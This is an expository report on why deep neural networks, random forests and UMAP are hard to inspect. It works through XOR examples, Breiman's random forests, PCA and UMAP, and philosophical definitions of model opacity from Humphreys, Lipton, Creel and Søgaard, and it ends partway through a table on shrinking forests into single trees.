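# Why deep neural networks, random forests and UMAP are hard to inspect

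## How the three methods work

Deep neural networks, random forests and UMAP are methods of machine learning, the branch of computing in which a program's behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Neural networks run many of the commercial systems that recognise objects in photographs or handle human language. Random forests are a common choice for data in tables, in fields from ecology to econometrics. UMAP makes flat maps of data with hundreds or thousands of measurements per item, and biologists use it to look at gene activity in single cells. All three have a reputation for being opaque, in the sense that a competent person can print out every number in a model and still not understand how it works by inspecting it. The difficulty comes from what the numbers are and how they got their values.

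### Training and test error

A predictive model takes measured quantities, called input variables, and returns an output. The input variables might be a patient's age and blood pressure, or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The output may be a class, such as "spam" for an email, or a number, such as the sale price of a house. The model computes the output from the inputs through arithmetic or comparisons that use internal numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters using examples whose correct answers are already known. Before training, the user chooses other settings, called hyperparameters, such as the number of trees in a random forest.

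A model can do well on its training examples just by storing them, so it should be judged by its test error, which is measured on examples not used in training. The test error is the share of wrong answers or, for numerical outputs, the typical size of the error. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) set aside a random tenth of each of his smaller data sets, grew forests on the rest and counted the mistakes on that tenth. He did this 100 times per data set and averaged the results, so that one lucky draw would have little effect.

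A low test error doesn't show how a model reaches its answers. Two models can both make no mistakes and still have very different internal structures, even on a very small task. In the XOR ("exclusive or") task, the inputs are two switches, x1 and x2, each either off (0) or on (1). The model should output 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise. There are only four possible inputs, so the training data can cover every case, and the only remaining question is whether a model fits all four.

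### A decision tree for two switches

A decision tree is a branching series of tests, each on a single input variable. The first test is the root. Each result leads either to a further test or to a leaf, which holds an output. For the switches, a tree with four leaves is enough:

- If switch 1 is off, look at switch 2: output 0 if it is off, 1 if it is on.
- If switch 1 is on, look at switch 2: output 1 if it is off, 0 if it is on.

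Those two lines are the whole model. A reader who has never heard of machine learning can check them against the task in a few seconds. In *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020) say this simple structure is why trees appeal to people who want to interpret their models.

Finding the tree can be harder than reading it. The usual algorithms are greedy. At each point they try every input variable and every cut-off, keep the split that looks best at that moment, and never revisit the choice. For two classes, a common rule is to pick the split that most lowers the average Gini impurity, which Biau and Scornet (2015), in *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, write as 2 × p0 × p1, where p0 and p1 are the shares of the two classes in a group of examples. The impurity is 0.5 for a group split evenly between the classes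 and 0 for a group with only one class.

On XOR, this measure does not help choose the first split. The four cases are half ones and half zeros, so the impurity is 0.5. Splitting on either switch gives two groups of two cases, each also half ones and half zeros, so the impurity stays at 0.5. A procedure that stops when no split helps would stop at the root and get half the cases wrong, while one that splits anyway reaches the correct tree with its next splits. *Lookahead*, in which the algorithm judges a split by the tree that could grow beneath it, also works, and *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) uses the same four cases to illustrate the benefit.

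With only two switches, the greedy algorithm can hardly go wrong, because there is nothing else to split on. Blanc and colleagues consider a panel of n switches of which only two matter. The four-leaf tree still computes the answer exactly, but no single switch is correlated with the answer, so a greedy algorithm may build a tree whose size grows like 2 to the power n (about a million for 20 switches) before it does better than guessing. So even for the most readable kind of model, training may not produce a short and exact version when one exists.

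### A neural network for the same task

The simplest alternative to a tree is a linear model, which multiplies each input variable by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results together with a constant. A linear model cannot compute XOR, because turning switch 2 on should raise the output when switch 1 is off and lower it when switch 1 is on, and one fixed weight for switch 2 cannot do both. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) show in the chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* of their textbook *Deep Learning* that the best linear model for XOR outputs 0.5 for every input.

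A neural network gets round this by computing some intermediate quantities first and taking the weighted sum of those. The intermediate quantities are hidden units, or neurons, and a group of them computed side by side makes up a hidden layer. Each unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the result through a fixed function that is not a straight line. The usual textbook choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. In symbols it is max(0, z). The textbook's network for XOR has two hidden units:

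h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2 × h2

The four inputs then go through as follows.

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | output | right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU changes the result only in the top row. With both switches off, the sum inside h2 is −1, and the ReLU turns it into 0. Without the ReLU, the output would be (x1 + x2) − 2 × (x1 + x2 − 1), which simplifies to 2 − x1 − x2. This is a linear model again, and it gives 2 instead of 0 when both switches are off.

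The network is as exact as the tree and about as small. It has nine parameters: four weights into the hidden units (1, 1, 1, 1), two biases (0, −1), two weights into the output (1, −2) and a final constant (0). Few people would recognise "exactly one switch is on" in that list. With some effort, a reader can work out from the table that h1 counts the switches that are on, h2 equals 1 only when both are on, and the output is the count, cancelled to 0 when both are on. The tree can be understood without this extra work.

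It also helps that the numbers, which Goodfellow and colleagues chose by hand, are whole. A real network gets its parameters from gradient descent, which is easiest to follow on a very simple model that outputs the same number b however the switches are set. The mean squared error is the squared difference between the output and the right answer, averaged over the four cases. When b = 0, this error is 0.5. The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as b changes. Here it is −1, so raising b a little will lower the error. Raising b to 0.1 lowers the error to 0.41. Further steps bring b towards 0.5, where the error is 0.25 and the gradient is zero, so the process stops.

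In a network every parameter has its own slope, and each step shifts all of them slightly at once. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described such a procedure for networks with hidden units, in which the weights are adjusted repeatedly to reduce the difference between the actual and the desired output. The weights start at small random values, and their final values depend on these starting values. Goodfellow and colleagues note that gradient descent could reach their XOR solution or other, equivalent ones, but that in practice it would usually not find one as clean.

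A slightly less clean version looks like this:

h1 = max(0, 0.4 × x1 + 0.4 × x2)

h2 = max(0, 2.5 × x1 + 2.5 × x2 − 2.5)

output = 2.5 × h1 − 0.8 × h2

Its output is identical to the textbook network's for all four inputs. It still encodes the count of switches, but in units of 0.4, and a reader would have to suspect the count was there to find it. This network is tidier than a typical trained network, because the two weights into each hidden unit still match.

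Networks in practical use differ from this one mainly in size. They feed one hidden layer into the next, and the number of layers is called the depth, which gives deep learning its name. Goodfellow and colleagues mention models with billions of parameters. The training examples specify what the last layer should output but not what the hidden layers should output, so nobody has assigned the hidden units a meaning.

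### Growing a random forest

A random forest is an ensemble, a model that combines the outputs of many simpler models, in this case decision trees. If an algorithm grew every tree in the same way from the same data, the trees would be identical and combining them would be pointless. Breiman's method therefore introduces randomness in two places.

The first is the data. For each tree, the algorithm draws a bootstrap sample by picking N examples at random from a training set of N, putting each one back before picking the next. Some examples therefore turn up more than once and others not at all. Suppose the training set is the four switch settings. One possible sample contains off-off once, off-on twice and on-on once, but not on-off. A tree grown on this sample will output 1 only when switch 1 is off and switch 2 is on, which is correct for every example in the sample but wrong for on-off.

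The algorithm also uses chance at every split, where it considers only a small random subset of the input variables and takes the best split among those. Biau and Scornet give the usual subset sizes as about a third of the variables when the output is a number, and the square root of their number when it is a class, for example 10 out of 100. A strong variable is therefore often unavailable, and the algorithm uses others instead. The trees grow until each leaf holds only a few examples, or just one, and the algorithm does not prune them (cut them back to a simpler form) afterwards.

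To make a prediction, the forest runs the new case down every tree. It outputs the most common prediction if the target is a class, and the average prediction if it is a number. In the switch example, any given setting is missing from about 32% of bootstrap samples (three quarters to the fourth power). A fully grown tree is right about every setting in its own sample, so on average at least 68% of the trees are right about any one setting, and with enough trees the majority is right about all four. Individual trees' errors are outvoted because they fall in different places in different trees, and the random choice of variables is meant to keep them from coinciding.

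Having many trees vote can greatly reduce the error rate. One of Breiman's data sets had 15,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples of letters of the alphabet, with 16 input variables. Individual trees in the forest got an estimated 19.8% wrong, compared with 3.5% for a hundred trees voting together.

Breiman obtained the single-tree figure without using the test set. Each tree's bootstrap sample leaves out about a third of the training examples, and those can serve as test cases for that tree. The error of the whole forest can be estimated in the same way, by counting for each example only the votes of trees that did not have it in their sample. This estimate is called the out-of-bag error, and in Breiman's earlier experiments it was as accurate as using a separate test set of the same size as the training set.

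A random forest consists of many big trees, 500 by default in the R package randomForest. Each is as readable as a tree of its size can be, but Breiman already called the mechanism of the whole forest a "black box".

### Maps of data: PCA and UMAP

Unlike trees, forests and networks, which all train on examples labelled with the right answers, dimensionality reduction works without labels. It replaces each item's many measurements with a few new coordinates, often two so that the result can be plotted on a page, chosen to preserve as much of the data's structure as possible.

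The classic method is principal component analysis (PCA), which goes back to the early twentieth century. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the input variables:

score = a1 × x1 + a2 × x2 + … + ap × xp

The weights a1 to ap are the loadings, and the value that an item gets is its score. PCA picks the loadings of the first axis to give the scores the greatest variance, with the squares of the loadings required to add up to 1 (otherwise doubling every weight repeatedly would increase the variance without limit). The second axis has the greatest variance among all those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The switches can't illustrate this because their four settings form the corners of a square, which has the same variance in every direction, so no axis has greater variance than another.

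Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, give a better example, with nine measurements for each of 88 fossil teeth of an early mammal from a quarry in South Wales. Three of the nine measure length, and six measure height and width. The first axis accounts for 78.8% of the total variation, and all nine of its loadings have the same sign. A tooth with a large absolute score is a large tooth, so the axis represents overall size. The second axis accounts for 16.7% and has negative loadings for the three lengths and positive ones for the other six, so it represents shape, from long and low to short and tall. On a plot of the two axes, the teeth form a compact cluster and a looser one, which probably come from different species, and the loadings show how the two differ.

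Jolliffe and Cadima inferred those meanings from the loadings, and they can be checked against the data. For example, the plot places tooth 58 among the largest, and it has the highest value on six of the nine measurements. But according to *Visualizing dimensionality reduction of systems biology data* (2012), it is quite difficult to give axes that combine many variables a biological, physical or chemical meaning. The axes also depend on the units of measurement, so analysts often rescale all variables to the same spread first. Still, the loadings are always available, and they relate every position on the plot to the original measurements through a weighted sum.

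UMAP, short for Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection, makes a map of the data that keeps near neighbours near (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018, *UMAP*). It first links each item to its nearest neighbours in the original data, with stronger links to closer ones. The number of neighbours is a hyperparameter. UMAP then arranges the items in the plane step by step, pulling linked items together and pushing others apart. The resulting positions are the embedding. Because UMAP predicts nothing, the user has no test error for judging whether the map is good.

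### What inspecting a model can mean

"Inspecting" a model covers several activities, and a model may allow some but not others. One is reading the parameters and saying what each contributes. This is easy for the four-leaf tree and also possible for the PCA of the teeth, which has nine loadings per axis. A patient person can do the same for the nine parameters of the XOR network if they already know what the network is for.

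Another way to inspect a model is to trace a single case from input to output. When both switches are on, the trace through the tree is that switch 1 is on, switch 2 is on, and the leaf holds 0. This trace also explains the output, which is 0 because both switches are on. In the network, h1 is 2, h2 is 1, and the output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. This trace is just as complete and correct, but it explains the output only to someone who knows what h1 and h2 stand for. A trace through a forest of 500 trees consists of 500 short reasons, which may disagree, and a trace through a network with billions of parameters is a calculation with billions of steps.

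The remaining option is to probe the model from outside, by changing an input and watching the output. Turning switch 1 on changes the output from 0 to 1 if switch 2 is off, and from 1 to 0 if switch 2 is on, so even here "the effect of switch 1" has no single value. Probing works on any predictive model because it uses only inputs and outputs, but this also means it cannot distinguish the XOR tree from the XOR network, which agree on every input. Four probes cover every setting of two switches, but thirty switches have more than a billion settings, so for models of practical size an investigator can only sample and has to decide which changes to try. UMAP makes no predictions, but an analyst can rerun it with a different number of neighbours, or without some of the data, and see which parts of the map stay put.

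## What it means to call a model opaque

A loan applicant may call a bank's scoring model opaque because the bank won't show it to her. An engineer at the bank who can see every parameter may call the same model opaque because she can't explain its outputs. Publishing the model might satisfy the applicant, but it wouldn't help the engineer explain those outputs. Philosophers and computer scientists have written several definitions to distinguish these complaints, and some ordinary models are opaque under one definition and transparent under another.

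### Secrecy and complexity

Burrell (2016) traced opacity to three sources, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Burrell describes the third as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning" (quoted in Creel, 2020, *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*). Training does not favour parameter combinations that a person could put into words.

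Secrecy can hide even a very simple model. Suppose a lender scores people by the formula

score = 600 + 5 × years in current job − 40 × missed payments

and keeps it as a trade secret. Applicants can't see how the score comes about, but anyone who can do arithmetic would understand the formula within a minute of seeing it. It isn't even a well-kept secret. An outsider who knew that the score was a weighted sum of these two quantities would need only three made-up applications: one with both quantities at zero, which scores 600, and two more that raise each quantity by one in turn, which reveal the weights.

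US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Doboszewski and Elder, drawing on work by Rudin, describe it as a black box because it is proprietary. Its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to inspect.

Complexity remains even after disclosure has removed secrecy and teaching has removed technical illiteracy, so Creel studies only the opacity that skilled people with full access still face. The lender's formula is not opaque in this sense. A secret neural network is both secret and complex, and publishing it would solve only the secrecy.

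### Steps that nobody can know

The philosophical term "epistemic opacity" comes from work on computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether the result is justified. Humphreys calls the process *essentially* epistemically opaque to that person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

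The lender's formula is epistemically opaque to an applicant until the lender publishes it. It is never essentially opaque, because anyone can do two multiplications. A calculation with billions of steps is essentially opaque to every human. The two forms of opacity therefore roughly match the distinction between secrecy and complexity, but they don't sort models into opaque and transparent ones. *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* notes that the definition applies to processes rather than systems, and only relative to a particular person in a particular situation. Humphreys also leaves some freedom over what is relevant. For example, one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to mention.

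Humphreys blamed the opacity of simulations on computations "so fast and so complex" that no group of people could reproduce or understand them. Creel rejects the part about speed, because even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but a programmer can read the log afterwards. The log of a long program could take more than a lifetime to check line by line, and a person who finished might still not understand how the steps work together.

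Humphreys illustrates that last difficulty with an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of tape. Although the tape would leave nothing out, nobody could find the turbulence or the temperature in it without a higher-level description.

Beisbart's *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (2026) counts the lack of such descriptions as a separate cause of opacity. Beisbart collected statements about opacity from working scientists and commentators and found that they describe trouble with specific tasks, such as accurately predicting a model's outputs. He treats these troubles as symptoms and concludes that Humphreys's notion fits some forms of machine learning and explains part of the trouble, but that other causes contribute.

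"Opacity" can be a general term for all the difficulties of inspecting a model, or it can name one specific problem that does much to explain them. The general use is closer to how scientists talk, but it lets two people agree that a model is opaque while having different problems in mind, and a solution to one problem may be mistaken for a solution to all of them. The narrow use avoids this confusion, but it means telling some scientists that their complaint is about something other than opacity. A reasonable compromise is to keep "opacity" as the general term and name the specific problems separately.

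### Reading a model whole or in parts

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, worked from the opposite side and distinguished three kinds of transparency:

- A model has *simulatability* if a person can take an input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
- It has *decomposability* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
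- *Algorithmic transparency* belongs to the training procedure. An example is a proof that training will arrive at a single solution.

Lipton noticed that simulatability can refer to the size of the whole model or to the computation needed for one prediction. A decision tree may have a vast number of nodes but need only a short path from root to leaf for any one case. In a published forest of 500 trees, each with 1,024 evenly arranged leaves, every case passes ten tests per tree. One prediction therefore takes 5,000 tests, which a person could work through in about seven hours at five seconds a test. The whole forest contains 511,500 tests, and reading them all at the same pace would take about 710 hours, or 18 working weeks.

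A persistent reader could go through the whole forest in 18 weeks. Each test would be easy to understand ("is this measurement above 4?"), so the forest is decomposable, at least test by test. It is also hard to call the forest essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, since the reader would have gone through every step. But the reader would probably still be unable to say why the forest classifies a particular scrawl as a G rather than a C.

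Lipton disputes the reputation of linear models as easy to interpret, concluding that no type of model is intrinsically interpretable. A compact neural network, Lipton argues, can be more transparent than a linear model with very many inputs or a very deep decision tree. For example, a linear model might multiply the brightness of each of a million pixels in a photograph by a weight and add up the results. A person who spent five seconds on each pixel would need 58 days of nonstop work to calculate one prediction.

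The million-term model does better on decomposability. Each weight is the change in the output when one pixel gets brighter by one unit and the others stay the same. Lipton warns against reading much more into a weight than that. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

Linear models are most transparent in their training, because the error has a simple shape and Lipton cites a proof that training converges to a unique solution. But if a model has a million terms and fewer than a million training photographs, infinitely many sets of weights reach the same lowest error, and the solution is unique only if the user adds a rule for choosing among them, such as a preference for small weights.

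Later authors have changed the meaning of algorithmic transparency, Lipton's third term. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines it as the ability to understand the procedure by which a model generates its output, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) likewise applies it to the path from input to output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats every simulatable model as decomposable and algorithmically transparent too. This is false in Lipton's original sense of algorithmic transparency, and the small XOR network is a counterexample. Anyone can work through its nine parameters by hand, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to find a solution like it.

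### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel also objects to simulatability because working through the path from one input to one output may reveal little about the rest of the model. For example, one input may immediately produce an error message while the rest of the program is incomprehensible. Creel therefore defines transparency as knowledge of the system at three levels.

Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm as a whole, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened in a particular run of the program, including the hardware and data it used.

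Each of these can be missing while the others are present. Cosmologists who implemented the same model in two standard software packages found coding errors by comparing the results, so they had known the algorithm without fully knowing what the code did. Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons, and reading the program would not reveal this. In Creel's third example, some scores for the risk of reoffending use the number of earlier arrests. If the police arrest one group more often than another for the same conduct, the scores inherit the bias, and a defendant who saw only the published formula could not tell.

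Much of the structure of a trained neural network, at least a small one, is visible. An engineer who has the weights and an input can compute the response of every hidden unit, but can't state the rules that the network as a whole is following, so the network lacks functional transparency. Creel adds that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that learns and one that results from learning. The first, gradient descent, is short enough to write on a page, but the second is hard to understand.

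### The finished model and its training

Boge (2022) separates how-opacity, which concerns the way a deep network learns, from what-opacity, which concerns what it has learned. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, shows why what-opacity matters with the example of a network that sorts medical scans into cancer and non-cancer by relying on non-medical information that got into the images by mistake. Its accuracy can look excellent, and its users may not know that it relies on this information. A researcher who discovered the mistake would know what the network had learned, but not how training had led it there. Ratti also reports that Humphreys later wrote of the "representational opacity" of deep networks, which covers both the content of the model that a network builds and how it builds it.

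Søgaard's distinction is similar but easier to apply. A model is inference-opaque if experts inspecting it cannot say why it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque if they cannot say how the training data led to its parameters.

A lookup table, which stores the right output for every possible input, can be easy to read row by row but too large to understand as a whole. With two on/off switches as inputs, it has four rows, and a reader soon spots the pattern. With thirty, it has more than a billion. Each row still has a plain meaning, and any row is easy to find if they are in order. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* counts the nearest-neighbour method as algorithmically transparent because its procedure is clear: find the most similar stored example and copy its class. The procedure for using a lookup table is even simpler.

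Yet nobody will find a pattern in the billion rows by reading them, even if there is one. An expert asked why the output is 1 for some setting could answer only that the table has a 1 in that row. That answer is a complete trace, but it is a weak reason because it doesn't apply to any other setting. If a reason has to cover more than one case, the large table is inference-opaque. It is not training-opaque, because each entry is copied from the answer in one training example.

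The forest of 500 trees belongs in the same category as the large table. Nobody can survey 500 routes and state the reason for the vote, but an expert who has the training data and a record of the random draws can recompute any threshold and see that it gave the best split available at that point. Both kinds of explanation fail for a deep network. Each step of gradient descent depends on the values of all the weights at that moment, so nobody can separate the contribution of any one example from the history of the whole run.

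From here on, this report uses "inference-opaque" and "training-opaque" in Søgaard's senses, extended from networks to other models, and "opaque" alone as the general term. Both of Søgaard's terms assume expertise and full access, so secrecy or a lack of technical knowledge cannot make a model opaque in these senses. The terms also distinguish random forests from deep neural networks, which a single notion of opacity would group together. Under both terms, an expert must be able to explain the model's behavior, whereas simulatability requires only that a person can trace the computation.

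One weakness of these definitions is that there is no fixed standard for what counts as saying why. The million-term linear model is plainly inference-opaque, but its training is harder to classify. A known set of equations determines the weights, but each weight depends on all the other pixels, so a full explanation of why one weight came out at 0.3 is a million terms long. Another weakness is that the phrase "on inspection" leaves open whether further tools could explain what people cannot work out by reading the model. Søgaard holds that a model's size makes it inference-opaque.

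### What the definitions mean for UMAP

Most of these definitions are about models that make predictions. Lipton dealt mainly with supervised learning, in which the training examples come with right answers. The questions need rewording for UMAP.

UMAP adjusts the positions of points on its map, and these positions are also its output, so there are no separate parameters to explain. Søgaard's two questions therefore become the single question of why a given point lies where it does.

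In PCA, the loadings give a short formula for a point's position. A cell on a UMAP plot has no such formula, because the neighbours that pull on it are also being moved by their own neighbours. *A Survey* (2025), which reviews methods of dimensionality reduction, notes that different runs may give slightly different embeddings unless the user fixes the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices. Fixing the seed improves run transparency by making the map repeatable, but it doesn't explain the position of any point.

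UMAP's learning algorithm was hard to understand even though its code is open source. According to *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (2023), researchers needed several years to work out which objective UMAP optimises in practice, and it remains unclear what convergence guarantees it has, if any. Researchers therefore had access to the code without functional transparency.

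The other question is what we can learn about the data from a point's position. This question hardly arises for a spam filter, because the user decides before training that an output of "spam" means spam. Nobody decides in advance what the axes of a UMAP plot mean, and McInnes and colleagues write that they have "no specific meaning". The pulls and pushes depend only on the distances between points in the plane, so a map turned by 90 degrees, with its axes swapped, would be exactly as good. That leaves the arrangement of the points relative to one another, but according to *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction*, one can say little with confidence about the structure of the input from a UMAP embedding, whereas a PCA embedding supports precise statements about variance.

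Knowing how a model produced its output does not settle what the output means. A biologist who could retrace every step UMAP took to position the points might still not know whether two clusters are two types of cell. A talk at PSA 2022, a philosophy of science conference, introduced the term "semantic opacity" for a problem in translating the output of an unsupervised model, which is trained without being given the right answers. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, makes a related distinction between internal opacity, which concerns how the model works, and external opacity, which concerns how it relates to the world.

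The table shows how the main definitions apply to a large deep network, the published forest of 500 trees and a UMAP plot of several thousand items.

| | Deep network | Random forest | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essentially opaque (Humphreys)? | Yes | Doubtful: 18 weeks of reading would cover every test | Yes |
| Simulatable (Lipton)? | No | One prediction, in a working day | No |
| Decomposable (Lipton)? | No: hidden units have no assigned meaning | Yes, test by test | No: axes have no specific meaning |
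| Training guaranteed to reach one solution (Lipton)? | No | Only with the random draws fixed | Unclear what it guarantees |
| Inference-opaque? | Yes | Yes | Yes: no short reason why a point lies where it does |
| Training-opaque? | Yes | No, given a record of the random draws | Yes: the same question as in the row above |
| Meaning of the output settled beforehand? | Yes | Yes | No |

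## Random forests: many trees voting at once

### Breiman's grades

Breiman, the statistician who introduced random forests, gave them an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), an essay on how statisticians choose their methods. He gave single decision trees a B for prediction and an A+ for interpretability.

Breiman supported the A+ he gave trees for interpretability with an anecdote. In the late 1970s he worked on a study of delays in criminal trials and grew a large tree that predicted how long a case in Colorado would take from arraignment to sentencing. He showed it to the state's judges on an overhead projector. One of the splits was on District N, which had longer delays than the other districts. Breiman did not comment on it, but as he left he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The judge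 had picked one claim out of a large model and compared it with an existing belief.

The grades for prediction rest on error rates for ten data sets, three of which show how much the benefit of voting varies.

| Data set | Test error, single tree | Test error, forest |
|---|---|---|
| Letters of the alphabet | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten ZIP Code digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |

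The single tree in this comparison was grown to work alone, so its error rate on the letters, 12.4%, is lower than the 19.8% for the randomised trees inside a forest. Voting still removes almost three quarters of the single tree's errors on the letters, but hardly any on the diabetes data. Breiman also looked at four data sets from an earlier contest between 18 methods. The forest would have ranked first on all four, and the next best method had an average rank of 7.3.

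No measurement supports the F for interpretability. Breiman wrote that delving into the "tangled web" behind a vote of 100 trees would be a "Herculean task". *Random Forests* calls a forest "impenetrable as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go". Breiman thought this mattered in medical experiments, for example, where researchers need to know which variables work together to produce the accuracy. As a first step, he scored the importance of each variable. Neither work explains why a forest should get an F when each of its trees gets an A+.

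### What a vote does to a tree

The effect is easiest to see in a forest of the smallest possible trees. Suppose there are three trees, each of which checks a different yes/no variable and votes for its value, and the forest returns the majority vote. A single tree can give the same result by checking the first variable and then the second. If the two values agree, they already form a majority and the tree can stop. If they differ, it checks the third. This tree has six leaves, two for the cases in which the first two variables agree and four for the cases in which the third decides. The forest also has six leaves, two per tree, so combining the trees doesn't add any.

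With more voters, the single tree grows much faster than the forest:

| Trees in the forest | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the smallest equivalent single tree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 11 | 22 | 924 |
| 21 | 42 | 705,432 |
| 101 | 202 | about 4 × 10^29 |

A computer that wrote out a billion leaves a second would need about 13 trillion years for the last of these trees.

Asking the questions in a cleverer order does not help. Take a case in which exactly 51 of the 101 variables are yes. The tree can't answer "yes" until it has checked all 51, because if any unchecked one were a no, the majority would be no. The path to the leaf therefore contains exactly those 51 yeses, and two cases with different sets of 51 yeses must end at different leaves. There are C(101,51) such sets, or about 2 × 10^29, so the tree needs at least that many "yes" leaves. By the same argument, it needs at least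 as many "no" leaves, for a total of C(102,51), or about 4 × 10^29. A tree that checks the variables in a fixed order and stops as soon as one side has 51 votes has exactly this many leaves, so it is as small as possible.

The path to a leaf is a complete reason for a single tree's output, but in the forest it explains only one of 101 votes. A complete reason for the forest's output has to combine the paths from at least 51 trees. The forest has only 202 leaves to read, but the number of possible combinations is astronomical.

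However, "Answer yes if more than half of the variables are yes" describes the same model in one line. This rule is easy to understand, even though writing it as a tree takes 4 × 10^29 leaves. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the form of description and would disappear with a better one.

The objection is much weaker for a trained forest. "Count the votes" accurately describes every random forest in one line, including the one that recognises letters. In the example, it is also informative because every vote means the same kind of simple thing, such as "variable 17 is yes". In the letter forest, each vote is the result of a long series of tests on 16 measurements, and each tree arranges its tests differently. A one-line explanation of that forest would have to state what all those votes have in common, and there may be no short way to do so.

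### Søgaard's argument from size

Søgaard blames inference-opacity on the number of parameters. To test whether a property causes opacity, he adds it to a model that people accept as transparent and asks whether the model becomes opaque. If it does, that property is enough on its own to cause opacity. He doesn't remove properties from a deep network to see whether the network becomes clear, because that test fails if the network has several causes of opacity. Similarly, shortening the sentences in a book won't make it easy to read if its topic is also hard.

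Søgaard's transparent models include a small decision tree and a small naive Bayes classifier. The classifier estimates how common each input variable's values are in each class, treating each variable separately, and multiplies these estimates to score the classes. Søgaard then imagines both models with a million or a billion parameters. He expects the objection that naive Bayes remains readable at any size, because a reader can take the variables one at a time and pick out the few that matter.

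He replies that there may not be a few that matter. A favourable film review of 50 words might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a review of 100 words might contain eight and four. "These eight words outweigh these four" is a crude but usable explanation. As reviews get longer, the lists of words become too long to hold in short-term memory, and this kind of explanation stops working. A reader can't follow a tree with thousands of nested conditions for the same reason.

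Søgaard concludes that a model's large size is enough to make it inference-opaque. He does not think size is enough to make it training-opaque, since an expert could still recompute each parameter from the training data. In his test, other suspected causes, such as nonlinearity and hidden variables, do not make a small model inference-opaque. He conjectures that no small model is inference-opaque, because he found no counterexample in the literature, but he grants that he has no proof that size is the only cause.

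Søgaard also remarks that random forests are often said to be transparent, and he considers small ones clearly so. This seems to contradict Breiman's F, and it conflicts with *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, which says that single trees are conventionally treated as transparent and forests as opaque. The conflict mostly disappears once we specify the forest's size. Anyone can read a forest of three one-question trees, but Breiman was thinking of 100 fully grown ones. Forests are readable when small and unreadable when large, which is good evidence for Søgaard's view of size and means that any claim that forests are transparent should state how large they are.

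The majority vote is a problem for the view if size means the number of parameters. If the hand-built forest had a billion one-question trees instead of 101, nobody could remember the list of yeses, but an expert who inspected the forest could still explain that it answers "yes" because more than half of the variables are yes. This explanation is short and holds for every input. A similar explanation works for Søgaard's film reviews if all the words have equal weight, because "the positive words outnumber the negative ones" applies to a review of any length. That explanation fails for a real naive Bayes classifier, in which every word has its own weight.

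A large number of parameters therefore causes inference-opacity only if no pattern in the parameters allows a short description. Søgaard could accept this and measure size by the shortest accurate description that a person can use. The claim would then be easier to defend but less informative, since "a model is opaque if it has no short description" is close to the definition of inference-opacity. This kind of size is also much harder to measure than the number of leaves in a forest, because someone has to search for a shorter description to learn whether one exists.

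### Shrinking a forest

The strictest way to inspect a forest is to replace it with a single tree that gives the same output for every possible input. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, developed an algorithm that finds the smallest such tree. It divides the space of possible inputs into boxes, using every threshold the forest applies to each input variable. Inputs in the same box pass and fail the same tests, so the forest gives them the same output. The algorithm then finds the smallest tree that never puts boxes with different outputs in the same leaf, reusing its solutions for small groups of boxes to solve larger ones.

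Vidal and colleagues tried this on six data sets with forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves. The table gives average results for four of the data sets and for all six. The exact trees in the table are the shallowest possible.

| Data set | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the exact single tree | Leaves after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 36 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 79 |
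| Credit applications (FICO) | 47 | 71 | 16 |
| Pulsar candidates (HTRU2) | 43 | 20 | 13 |
| Average of all six | 51 | 567 | 33 |

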